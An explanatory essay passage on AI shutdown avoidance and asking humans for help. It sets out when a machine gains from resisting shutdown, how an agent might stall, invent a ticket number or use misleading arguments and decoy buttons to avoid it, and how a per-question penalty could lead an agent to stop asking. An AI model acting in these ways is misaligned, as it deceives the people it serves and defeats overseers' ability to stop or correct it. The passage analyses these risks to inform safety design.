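A rule's success at a support desk doesn't show that it would hold against a more capable machine. Higher stakes make the problem worse. Suppose a machine loses 1 point whenever it tries to block a person. A support agent that would lose 4 points in a transfer gains on average from trying only if more than a quarter of its attempts succeed. A machine that would lose 99 points by shutting down gains on average if just over 1 percent succeed. A safeguard that stops 19 attempts in 20 would therefore deter the support agent but not the other machine.

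Even at a support desk, code can force a transfer only after it registers a request. An agent can still stall the customer or, like Facebook's support bot, invent a ticket number. Thornley lists misleading arguments and a decoy button among the ways a machine might avoid shutdown, and the invented ticket works much like the decoy. The comparison holds up well here because neither kind of avoidance requires the agent to break through a barrier.

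Thornley doubts that training a machine not to manipulate its shutdown button could give real assurance. Manipulation has no simple definition, so the machine might learn to avoid only the methods its developers penalised. Even a general aversion to manipulation could be too weak to hold when the machine finds an unusually good opportunity. Enforcing the rule in separate code is safer as long as the machine can't get around that code. Carey's hard-coded stop had the same limit.

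### Harm with no data behind it

A shop can estimate w, the cost of a wrong answer, from a few hundred past mistakes, but nobody can estimate it that way for a harm that happens at most once.

Suppose asking costs $6, and a bad action does $10,000 of damage 99 percent of the time and $1 billion of damage otherwise. A bad action then does about $10 million of damage on average, almost all of it from the rare case. The machine should ask unless the chance that its action is bad is below about 6 in 10 million. If the rare case happens 0.1 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, that threshold is about ten times higher. We can't tell from records of ordinary mistakes which percentage is right.

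Calibration is just as hard to check at this level. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 6 in 10 million, a developer would need about 5 million comparable decisions in a row without an error.

Unrecorded errors also become more dangerous when the harm is irreversible. Records show no harm from a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so an AI that learns only from them learns not to ask for human review. At the support desk, random audits can correct this because wrong refunds keep occurring. For irreversible harm, developers would have to train the AI on invented disasters or close calls, and in both cases they would be guessing how large the harm would be.

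One response is to let the machine use a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify a single figure. Neth warns that this can undermine deference, because agents that dislike such ambiguity sometimes reject information even when getting it takes no effort or resources.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the problem without assigning a penalty to disaster. The agent faces a long series of situations, and in each it can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every action has some chance of causing irreparable harm. The agent never observes that chance and can learn only from the mentor.

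One proof concerns an agent that asks a mentor for help in a share of situations that shrinks toward zero. In the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, so that the mentor's answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess may carry little risk, but the risks accumulate. For example, after 5,000 wrong guesses that each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of having avoided one is below 1 percent.

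The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern of limited complexity and her action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give a method in which the agent mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor at random from time to time and whenever a situation is too unlike those in which she chose the action it is considering. As the number of situations grows, the share in which it asks approaches zero, and so does its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

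*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change what the agent can do later. It shows that an agent can earn high reward in these settings while asking for help less and less often.

This is the best available reply to the problem of setting w, because the agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar and doesn't need to estimate the harm. But the guarantee can still require many questions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound in the 2024 paper allows roughly 100,000 questions in a million decisions if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if ten numbers do. The mentor must also be almost always safe, and she supplies the right action rather than only vetoing a wrong one.

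The method also assumes that the agent will ask whenever the rule requires it. If developers add a penalty for each question and train the agent on the resulting score, the agent has a reason to treat unfamiliar situations as familiar. At a support desk, too high a penalty leads to wrong refunds, which the shop can count and correct. Under this method, it stops the agent from asking the questions the guarantee depends on, and developers may not get a second chance to lower it.
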